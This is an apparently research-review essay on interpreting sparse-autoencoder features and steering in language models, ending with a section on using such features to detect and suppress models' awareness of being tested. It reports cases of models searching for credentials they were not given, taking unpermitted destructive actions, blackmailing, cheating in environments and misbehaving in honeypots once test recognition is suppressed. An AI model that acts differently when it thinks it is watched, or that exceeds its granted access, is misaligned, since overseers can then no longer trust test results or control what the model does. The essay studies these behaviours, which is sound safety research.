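Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar entities suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin (an unknown name) plays, Haiku declined to answer. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named an apparently random sport. In the reverse experiment, activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse to say which sport Michael Jordan plays.

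A model can recognize a name and still give a wrong answer about it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that other people had written. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and suppressing them eventually led Haiku to decline. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both recognition and accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. The spread of activity across a model's neurons distinguished famous from invented names with an AUROC of at least 0.95 at every size. But the smallest model described none of 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest described 19.

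Ferrando and colleagues defined "known" by whether the model answered correctly, so their groups don't separate recognising a name from recalling facts about it. A famous athlete whom a small model recognises but always describes wrongly would count as unknown. The label "name about which the model can recall facts" fits their selection better than "familiar name".

A later test weakens the claim that these features normally control refusals. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the steering result, raising the share of questions that Gemma declined from 33% to 79%. But when they set the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range, the share changed by only 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). They also copied the feature's value from questions about unknown entities into matching questions about known ones. This reproduced 12% of the usual difference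 in refusals, and the interval included zero.

The feature still separated known from unknown entities on new examples, with an AUROC of 0.745, so its label describes what it detects more accurately than how it affects the model's output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a larger gap between detection and effect. A direction that perfectly distinguished fake from real places pushed the model's output towards fabrication instead of refusal.

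### Words for doubt

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a more general uncertainty feature. After removing the questions that the smaller Gemma 2B had refused, they found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. On ordinary web text, the same feature was most active on reports that a fire was still under investigation or that police had not disclosed a patient's condition. Those passages support the content label "undisclosed information". The model may also use the feature for facts that it doesn't know, but each use needs its own evidence.

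One test would be to give the model a report in which a named speaker says the cause of a fire is unknown, then ask who said so. The question is easy, so a feature for the model's own lack of knowledge should not be active, while a feature for undisclosed information still should be.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that only 307 of 24,576 SAE features in GPT-2 were related to correctness after correction for multiple tests. The features most closely associated with wrong answers included ones for hedging language. Each feature explained less than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%.

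In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) deliberately used doubt words to build uncertainty directions. They sorted words for doubt and certainty into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they calculated the direction at an intermediate layer that would, on average, make the model more likely to write it. Within each category, they then subtracted the average direction for the certainty words from the average for the doubt words. The words used to build each direction are therefore known, and the method doesn't require training an SAE or marking answers as right or wrong.

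Their score for a whole reasoning trace is

S = A × H̄

where A measures how closely the model's activity at the end of its reasoning matches the four directions, and H̄ is the average entropy of the tokens in the trace. They tested the score on three models with 24 to 31 billion parameters and four benchmarks. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.71.

Wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning, and length alone scored 0.69. When Braun and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the score for length fell to 0.52 and their combined score for entropy and the word directions fell to 0.69. In that comparison, entropy alone scored 0.66 and the word directions alone scored 0.67, so each adds some information that the other lacks. Controlling for length removes some of the influence of difficulty, but questions that produce equally long reasoning can still differ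 in difficulty.

Adding one of the directions to the model's activity made it hesitate over simple questions. This is weak evidence that the directions track the model's uncertainty, because Braun and colleagues built them to make doubt words more likely. Their token-by-token readings may not track it either. In an answer stating that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, the tokens read as "incompleteness". That reading may come from the missing information the sentence describes, since the model could be entirely sure that Shakespeare left this out. The four shares at each token also always add up to one, so they show the mix of categories but not the amount of uncertainty.

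### Competing features

Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, studied relations between features rather than labeling each one, on the idea that a model choosing between several answers might activate features that suppress each other. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers from Gemma 2 2B to each question in PopQA, a collection of short factual questions, and calculated the entropy of their first words. Some pairs of features were more negatively correlated across 200 high-entropy questions than across 200 low-entropy ones, and the difference was significant at two of the 13 layers studied.

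Both groups came from the same dataset, which controls for the general format. Harshavardhan infers that any difference must come from the model's uncertainty, but PopQA questions vary in how obscure their subjects are, so the high-entropy group may contain more unfamiliar names. First words are also an imprecise measure of how much the model's answers vary, because "He was a painter" and "The man was a painter" begin differently but give the same answer.

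Steering along the difference between two rival features changed 20% of answers, compared with 14% for a random direction, so competition may have some influence on the output. A correlation across many questions can't give a score to one question, so to predict errors Harshavardhan measured how strongly the directions of the most active features point away from each other. This measure had an AUROC of 0.689, well below the 0.808 for the probability of the model's most likely token. Both figures may be higher than they would be on ordinary questions, because the 400 test questions left out those with intermediate entropy.

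### What the question alone predicts

Any claim that a feature detects likely errors needs a comparison with predictions made from the question alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes on a model's activity with classifiers that used only properties of the question, such as its wording, length, subject and expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, activity improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points, which was within the variation between test runs.

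Activity was more useful for predicting whether Qwen would refuse or give a wrong answer, with an advantage of 7.4 points. But all 147 refusals were on questions about events after Qwen's training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. Refusal seems to have depended on the named year, since Qwen answered the obscure questions about earlier events, often incorrectly.

These results don't extend to every model. In Llama 3.2 3B, activity improved the prediction of correct answers by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. A similar comparison would show whether the three features that Patel and colleagues used at layer 18 improve predictions based on the question's subject and difficulty.

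The table gives the label that each result supports.

| Result | What it mainly measures | Confounds it controls for | Label that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, late layers | Spread | Correctness | "Evens out the answer scores", if tests of direct effects confirm it |
| Patel and colleagues, three features at layer 18 | Likelihood of being wrong | None of difficulty, subject or wording | "More active before wrong answers" |
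| Ferrando and colleagues, entity features | Not recognising a name | Type of entity | "Name about which the model can (or can't) recall facts" |
| Lindsey and colleagues, known-answer circuit | Not recognising a name | Little, since it rests on a few worked examples | "Known answer", including when the model is mistaken |
| Ferrando and colleagues, general feature | Hedging words and likelihood of being wrong | Type of entity | "Undisclosed information" |
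| Braun and colleagues | Hedging words and spread | Length of the reasoning | "Close to words for doubt" |
| Harshavardhan | Spread | Dataset and general format | None for a single feature |

### Separating uncertainty from difficulty

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, held difficulty fixed by comparing answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, attempted each logic puzzle several times, and a probe predicted success from its activity over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it stated an answer. Across 1,164 questions, token probabilities and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. But when one attempt at a question was right and another wrong, the probe gave the right one a higher score 74% of the time. A probe that measured only the question's difficulty would score both attempts the same, so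 it could do no better than chance.

The result comes from only 73 pairs. A second language model did about as well by reading the same 48 tokens, which means that much of the information was visible in the text. Researchers could still use the design to test features for uncertainty if they sorted the attempts by final entropy instead of correctness.

Patel and colleagues' models answered without writing out any reasoning, so they need a different test. Researchers could give the model a hard question along with an answer key it has reason to trust. The question would be just as hard, but the model would no longer have to be unsure of the answer. They could also ask the model to pick any of four letters, which spreads its probabilities without giving it a fact to be unsure about.

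| Prompt | Feature for spread | Feature for difficulty | Feature for being unsure of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question | Active | Active | Active |
| Same question with its answer key | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Same question with the key to another question | Active | Active | Active |
| "Pick any of these four letters" | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The third prompt checks whether a feature becomes inactive merely because the prompt contains an answer key. Researchers would need to confirm from the model's probabilities that it used the right key and ignored the wrong one. They should also measure the features at tokens before the last one, where the activity is less likely to be part of the answer scores.

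## Does steering show what a feature means?

Researchers often defend a label by steering. They amplify a feature labeled X, see more X in the model's output, and conclude that the label is right. When Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude described itself as the bridge, which would be hard to explain if the feature were unrelated to the bridge. The inference is weaker for a label such as "uncertainty", because steering can add hedging words to the output without lowering the model's confidence in its answer.

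### When steering only produces the cue

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly respond to certain words, from output features, which mainly make the model write certain words. In its tests on Gemma 2 models, one input feature was active on the word "primary". Strongly amplifying it made the model continue "She saw a" with "school school school", as if the last word had been "primary". This output would seem to confirm the label "education", even though the feature was responding to the word "primary".

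Few features were both input and output features. Input features tended to be in early layers and output features in late layers, so the texts that activate a feature are often a poor guide to what it does when amplified.

Arad and colleagues measured steering success by how often the output contained the words the feature most directly promotes, while also checking that the text was fluent. This is a reasonable way to find a feature that makes a story mention hair, but for an "uncertainty" feature it would count words like "perhaps". Testing a process label requires an outcome that those words can't produce by themselves, such as the number of planted mistakes the model corrects.

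### Leaving the range of natural activity

Amplifying a feature can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found departures from the model's usual states with three common intervention methods, including replacing a layer's activity with an SAE's reconstruction of it.

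They also built a tiny network in which an intervention gives the expected answer through the wrong mechanism. The network adds up the outputs of three units, and a total above zero means "class A". They calculated the difference between the average A input and the average B input, then added it to each B input. Many steering directions are also differences between two averages.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
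|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B inputs into class A. For the first, it works through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs, so the result is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. For the second, it works through unit 1, which the network also uses for a natural A input. A researcher who looked only at the totals would count both as successes.

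Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only that steering changes the answer, how it does so doesn't matter. They also show that an intervention that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another, so testing a few prompts may not reveal the problem.

### Directions that the model does not normally use

Steering shows what happens when activity changes along a direction, but the model's ordinary behaviour may hardly depend on such changes. For example, Che and Li could make Gemma decline more questions by steering with the unknown-entity feature, but strengths within the feature's natural range had almost no effect. Steering along the good–bad direction in the maze also changed some moves, although the model hardly seemed to rely on that direction.

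There is also a mathematical reason why an effect can't single out one direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the approximation that a small push of strength α along a direction v changes the output scores by

αJv

where the matrix J describes how sensitive the scores are to each part of the activity. If J turns some other vector w into zero, then v + w has the same effect as v. Suppose the scores depend on only the first two of three numbers. Pushing along (1, 2, 0) and along (1, 2, 9) then changes the output equally, although the activity could have very different readings along the two directions. A label based only on the effect would fit both.

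Their experiments are less convincing than their argument. In the main one, they added a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector and found that the output hardly changed. But the original vector was still there, so its effect could easily survive. They also found that vectors from two extraction methods produced similar outputs, even though the vectors often pointed in quite different directions. The outputs would also be similar if neither vector had much effect.

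### Two ways to prevent an unsafe act

The Claude Mythos Preview system card reports a case in which the sign of a steering effect would have been misleading. An early version of the model had to submit a code change but lacked the credentials to sign it. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched for credentials that nobody had given it.

The researchers resampled the episode while amplifying or suppressing this feature. Both changes made the search less frequent. When they suppressed the feature, the model didn't consider the search and carried on with the task by ordinary means. When they amplified it, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other episodes, moderate amplification made the misaligned act more frequent, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

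A researcher who tried only suppression might label this feature "inclination to act unsafely", because suppressing it reduced unsafe behaviour. One who tried only amplification might choose "caution". The rate of the unsafe act doesn't show which label is better. The model's replies are more informative because they can show whether it refused to do the act or never thought of it.

Anthropic suggests that the feature both represents the risky act and carries a negative connotation, which triggers refusal when it is strong enough. As support, the system card reports that the ten emotion directions closest to the feature are all unpleasant and agitated, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The feature's cosine similarity with these three was only 0.13. This is more than chance would usually produce among thousands of dimensions, but the directions are still nearly perpendicular, at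 about 83 degrees. The ten emotions also resemble one another, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

The label "this code is unsafe" might be enough to explain the steering effects, without any negative emotion. Amplifying the concept of risky code could make the model more likely to come up with the search, while a strong signal of danger could make it refuse because it was trained to refuse dangerous tasks. To compare the two explanations, researchers could amplify the feature while the model describes a program that someone else wrote. The description should sound disgusted or angry if the feature carries a negative emotion, but should list more risks in a neutral tone if the feature only marks code as unsafe.

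The system card also reports that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). A label based on a steering effect in one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the same texts activate the feature in both.

### Peaceful and destructive

The emotion directions gave another unexpected result. Anthropic took real coding sessions, cut them off just before the model did something destructive without permission, and had the model continue. The model took destructive actions more often with positive directions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" strengthened, and less often with negative ones such as "frustration" and "paranoia". Strengthening the directions for "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" also made destructive actions less frequent.

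Changes in deliberation seem to explain this result. The positive directions made the model less likely to stop and think before acting, and the negative ones made it more likely to. In the unsteered sessions, positive emotion activity was also higher, and negative emotion activity lower, before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, so it is less likely that steering created the relationship.

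In Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, strengthening "calm" and suppressing "desperate" reduced blackmail. Similar emotions can therefore accompany less misbehaviour in one experiment and more in another, though the models and tasks also differed. The label "peaceful" could be correct in both cases, because a relaxed agent may be less likely to resort to blackmail and also less likely to check a command before running it. Neither result justifies labeling the direction "safe" or "unsafe".

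The published chart of these effects shows the rate under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This works when the two have opposite effects. But steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature in either direction prevented the act, and a feature like this could score close to zero and look irrelevant.

### Strength, layer and context

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) had reported some of these difficulties two years earlier. It steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. The model's general knowledge held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range.

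Even within this range, features had effects that their labels didn't suggest. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration itself. Some features' effects matched their labels better. For example, amplifying "neutrality and impartiality" reduced bias in all nine categories tested.

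Ronge and colleagues point out that the safe range only shows where steering does little damage. A feature with no effect would have a wide safe range. Their replication, on Llama 3.1 8B with an SAE for each of its 32 layers, reproduced many of the basic results. Amplifying a coffee feature in layer 18 changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and suppressing the feature removed coffee from an answer about Swedish breakfasts.

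Other results depended on the settings. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaos, and in late layers it had little effect. The useful strength also varied between features, and small changes in it could matter:

| Label | Start of the sentence | Without steering | With amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of tennis | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball | Soccer at strength 1, tennis at 2 |
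| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | Margarita | Coffee at strength 5, hot tea at 6 and 8 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | Hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

These are selected examples, and the researchers fixed the random seed, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Any slight disturbance might have turned baseball into soccer. The results show that such failures are easy to find, but they don't show how common they are.

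Context also affected whether a feature was active. A feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in layer 18 with slightly different labels. They chose ten terms to match each label, but the features did not reliably respond most to the terms chosen for them.

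In one case, steering exposed a wrong label. A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, which it normally completed with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote about a casket instead. The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff", so its activity on "coffin" and the effect of suppressing it both contradict the label. If the researchers had tested suppression only on sentences about coffee, the label would have seemed correct.

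### Causal relevance and causal role

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role. A part of a system is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Steering can establish that a part is relevant without showing which of several possible roles it has, as it did for "unsafe and risky code".

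Their example comes from the zebra finch, a songbird. When researchers temporarily silence one brain region, the bird's singing immediately gets worse, which suggests that the region is needed for song. But when they destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted circuits downstream, so its effect did not show what the region itself does.

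Language models can compensate much faster. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model sometimes make up for the loss within the same run, though how much depends on the input. Removing a part can therefore understate its normal contribution, whereas the sudden silencing in the bird overstated it.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers making causal claims should state the assumptions that connect the experiment to the claim. For an SAE, one assumption is that the features are the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activity. Another is that no feature breaks down into simpler ones. Steering tests neither assumption, since an arbitrary direction can also change the output. Lin and Liu cite evidence that about a third of the features in a larger SAE are missing from a smaller one trained on the same data.

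Lin and Liu checked ten well-known interpretability papers, including the two that introduced Anthropic's SAE work. None had a section on the assumptions behind its conclusions. In eight, a measure of success, such as the effect of removing a component, at least partly replaced an argument for those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and a single person coded them, so the count doesn't estimate how common the problem is. They also report finding no such section in 30 papers, but their coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details for these, and the section would normally be in the main text. Their proposal, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that authors should name their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

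### Steering at several strengths

Defenders of steering can answer many of these objections with better experiments, such as measuring a dose-response curve, which shows how the output changes over a range of steering strengths in both directions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, did this for several features in Qwen3-1.7B. They included one labeled "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", and another labeled "humans creating art", for which they counted answers containing philosophical vocabulary.

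| Strength | "AI self-disclaimer": answers with a disclaimer | "Humans creating art": answers with philosophical words |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 3.1% | 0% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| 500 | 34.4% | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 91.7% |

The second feature behaves much as a simple account would predict, apart from a slight drop at the end. The first doesn't, because amplifying it also reduces disclaimers. At strength 500, the model often wrote about being "deep in contemplation" instead of giving a disclaimer.

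A curve like this can also mean that the model has broken down. A third feature showed a similar drop at strength 1,000, but 89% of those answers were loops or nonsense. The usual automatic check, which looks for repeated words and very short answers, flagged none of the answers steered with the disclaimer feature at strength 500. A stricter check for repeated phrases and a narrow vocabulary passed only 12 of those 96 answers, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

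The researchers found a more fluent example in Gemma 2 2B. Suppressing another disclaimer feature reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share with a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. But the label predicts the drop in disclaimers, and "we" may be the model's usual wording when it is not contrasting itself with humans. This case is therefore weaker evidence against the label than Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest.

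### Random directions and removal

A second improvement is to compare the feature with random directions that change the model's activity by the same amount. Without this comparison, researchers can't rule out that an effect comes from the size of the change. In an earlier study, random features improved a reasoning model's accuracy almost as much as selected ones.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, including the disclaimer feature, and compared the effect with that of random directions. Each feature's direction has length one, but the sum of the three has length 1.91, so a joint strength of 500 moves the activity by about 955. They therefore used random directions at strength 1,000. When they suppressed the three features, 7 of 72 answers contained recipes or instructions filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 6 of 2,400 answers with random directions,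 and in none of 360 when they suppressed other sets of three features.

The damage was therefore specific to these three features, although the random directions also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Steering in random directions shows what a push of that size does to the model, so outperforming it is stronger evidence than outperforming the unsteered model.

The same experiment shows why researchers should be careful with removal. Suppressing any one of the three features at strength 500 left the recipes and instructions intact, perhaps because the other two compensated. Suppression also differs from strict removal. Setting a feature to zero removes only the activity that was there, whereas subtracting a fixed amount can push the activity far below zero, into a range the feature never reaches naturally.

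Researchers can reduce this last problem by using only strengths that occur on real text, as Che and Li did. Even at those strengths, ordinary steering moves activity in a straight line, but natural activity may lie on a curved surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes *manifold steering*, which moves activity along the surface instead. Researchers must first work out the surface's shape, which may be much harder for "revising an answer" than for something with a natural order, such as the days of the week.

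### Predicting what should stay the same

Hu and colleagues also recommend stating in advance which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. In a similar test of planning, Hanna and Ameisen held other features fixed to see whether the effect on "an" went through them.

For the "Wait" feature, researchers could plant mistakes in half-finished solutions, amplify the feature and let the model continue. Each explanation predicts a different combination of results:

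| If amplification… | Planted mistakes corrected | Correct steps changed | Use of "wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| only produces the word | No change | No change | More |
| makes the model doubt everything | More | More | Probably more |
| helps the model to revise wrong answers | More | No change | More only where it makes corrections |
| disturbs the model in general | Fewer | More | Unpredictable |

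Useful revision and indiscriminate doubt can both correct mistakes. To distinguish them, researchers can test the prediction that useful revision will leave correct steps the same. They should decide beforehand how large a change in those steps would count against the prediction, since steering will nearly always change something slightly.

### What a combined result would support

Suppose the "Wait" feature passed all of these tests. Strengthening it within its natural range made the model correct more mistakes, while adding random directions of the same size did not. Setting it to zero left more mistakes uncorrected. The model left correct steps unchanged throughout, and the results held for algebra, history and code. Researchers could then conclude that, in this version of the model and on tasks like these, the feature helps the model revise wrong answers. This finding, together with evidence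 that the feature is active when the model makes such revisions, would justify a process label far better than a single steering demonstration would.

It would not show that the feature is the model's whole mechanism for revision, or the only direction with this effect. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Position*, make the same distinction for refusal. If an intervention changes how often a model refuses, researchers can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts designed to get around it.

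Even if the feature increases corrections on average across a thousand problems, it may have had no effect on a particular solution where it was active. To find out, researchers would have to rerun that solution with the feature set to zero and everything else unchanged, enough times to distinguish the feature's effect from randomness in the model's choice of words.

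## Can such labels support claims about a model's safety?

AI companies test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. If the model can recognise a test, its good behaviour may show only how it acts when it recognises one. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". They have used labelled features and other directions to detect and suppress it, hoping to find out whether a model still behaves well when it doesn't recognise a test.

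### From a label to a safety claim

Several steps lie between the label "evaluation awareness" and that conclusion, and each adds an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| From the label to "this feature is active when the model thinks it is in a test" | The feature doesn't just follow the format or topic of the prompt |
| From there to "once researchers suppress the feature, the model no longer thinks it is in a test" | No recognition remains elsewhere in the model |
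| From there to "the model now behaves as it would without that belief" | Suppression changes nothing else that affects behaviour, such as the model's attention to ethics |
| From there to "the model behaves well whenever it doesn't think it is in a test" | The tests resemble real use, and there are enough of them to reveal rare failures |

Finding a problem this way is easier than ruling one out. If a model starts to misbehave when researchers suppress the feature, they have a reason to investigate even if the label is slightly wrong. Continued good behavior is reassuring only if all four assumptions hold.

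### Recognising a test or its format

Researchers usually train a probe for evaluation awareness to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chatbot requests. The two differ in format as well as purpose, so the probe could learn either. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied format and purpose separately, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova had another model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The tests in a casual format were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The table shows how often two probes classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation. The standard probe learned from the first and third rows only, and the paired probe learned from all four.

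| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First lines of MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently responded to the layout. It classified almost none of the ordinary requests as evaluations when they had an academic tone but kept their free form.

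The paired probe suggests that the model also represents the purpose of a prompt, but the probe may have learned two other cues instead. The first line of a MuTual dialogue opens a scripted conversation, so it has a recognisable style and doesn't ask the model to do anything. DeepSeek-V3 produced all the reformatted requests, and its style may be recognisable too. Devbunova tested the probe on new prompts from the same four sets, so a probe that relied on these cues would still have scored well. Casual test questions from another source would be a better check.

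The standard probe's mistakes are also partly defensible. People seldom send a chatbot a question with four lettered options, and a model that is good at recognising tests might reasonably classify one as a test, since it cannot check where the prompt came from. The 94.5% are errors if the label means "this prompt comes from a test", but some may be correct if it means "the model classifies this prompt as a test".

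Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations, although researchers use these collections of harmful requests to test whether models refuse. The model may not have recognised the prompts as tests, since a malicious user might send the same requests. It may also have recognised them without the probes detecting it, and the probes' output can't distinguish between these two cases.

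Larger models may rely less on format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with one billion or more parameters whether prompts came from a test or from real use, and why. In models with fewer than five billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned format or artificial-looking details. In the two largest models, with about 12 billion parameters or more, about 60% did, and about 35% concerned remembered benchmarks or the apparent purpose of the prompt. Estimates of each token's influence on the answer were consistent with this. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total influence in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

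A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that determined its answer, and asking about tests makes it consider a possibility it might otherwise have ignored. Singh and Chaudhary also tried to reverse the "test" verdicts. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like wording reversed 48% of them on average, steering reversed 27%, and combining the two reversed about 71%. Steering worked best in the two largest models. Devbunova's result for an 8-billion-parameter model is therefore a reason to check whether larger models also respond to format, but it doesn't show that their awareness of tests is only a response to format.

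### Recognition that the model doesn't mention

Models often write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Researchers can count these remarks without interpreting any features. It is harder to measure how often a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal readings with what models wrote. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction separated benchmark prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Another model then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. The rank correlation between the readings and these scores was below 0.19, and in four of the six models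 a random direction did better.

Part of the reason is that the models hardly ever mentioned tests. If a share p of the answers mention one, and the readings rank exactly those answers highest, the rank correlation is only

√(3p(1 − p))

In the model that mentioned tests most, p was 0.061, which gives a maximum correlation of about 0.41. In the model that mentioned them least, p was 0.0017 and the maximum was about 0.07, so even a perfect measure would have had a low correlation. The comparison with random directions is more damaging, because the same limit applied to them.

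Heidari and colleagues could nevertheless make models mention tests by steering towards the evaluation end of the direction. This raised the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the models they steered. But the direction came from prompts about evaluators, so adding it may simply have made words about evaluation more likely.

Anthropic estimated unspoken awareness of being tested in its own models with natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activity in words. The descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on 16% of runs in a test of destructive actions during coding. In real conversations on Claude's website, from users who had allowed Anthropic to train on their data, the figure was below 1%. This makes it unlikely that the descriptions mention tests regardless of the input. However, these conversations differ from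 benchmark problems in subject and format as well as purpose. A comparison with real coding sessions would show how much of the 26% comes from subject and format.

More recent system cards use internal readings to score transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that the readings connect evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or higher was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

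cheema's main objection is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. A reader told that awareness shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts still doesn't know how much worse the model would have behaved without it. Awareness also may not have shaped the choice in all of those transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAE labels and verbalizer explanations didn't help another model predict whether editing a prompt would change behaviour, and the judge has a similar task. Anthropic could check a sample of the 43% by removing the signs of a test from the prompts and rerunning the scenarios.

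A simple version of this experiment needs no label. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in one environment. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and the line may have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. Awareness is also harder to remove than to add. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so it might cheat more than 34% of the time when it suspects nothing.

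### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit tried to remove the model's awareness of being tested, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to at most 8–9%. To find directions to suppress, Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and compared an early post-training version of the model with the final one. It picked four features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety".

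They found six more features by less systematic methods, such as checking which features were active when the model said it was in a test. One was labeled "living in a simulation or dream". They derived four more directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activity after "The following is a real scenario" from the activity after "The following is a fictional scenario".

The ten features had content labels, from which the researchers inferred evaluation awareness; none was labeled "evaluation awareness". The choice of features also involved judgement. On one set of test scenarios, the ten features that gained the most activity included ones for structured documents, fragments of words and JavaScript code. A reader could therefore have inferred from the same list that training had made the model more sensitive to formatting.

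The main experiment used 100 honeypots, scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior from a model. In one of them, Claude has been secretly sharing a company's techniques with students and can delete the evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, Claude wrote that it was being tested in more than 80% of the honeypots and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests significantly less often. Suppressing some, but not all, of them also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1–5% of the scenarios.

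As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never caused a misaligned action, so steering strength alone does not explain the misbehaviour. But a random feature may have nothing to do with the scenarios. A stricter control would suppress features that are as active in the scenarios as the chosen ones but have unrelated labels, such as "structured document formatting".

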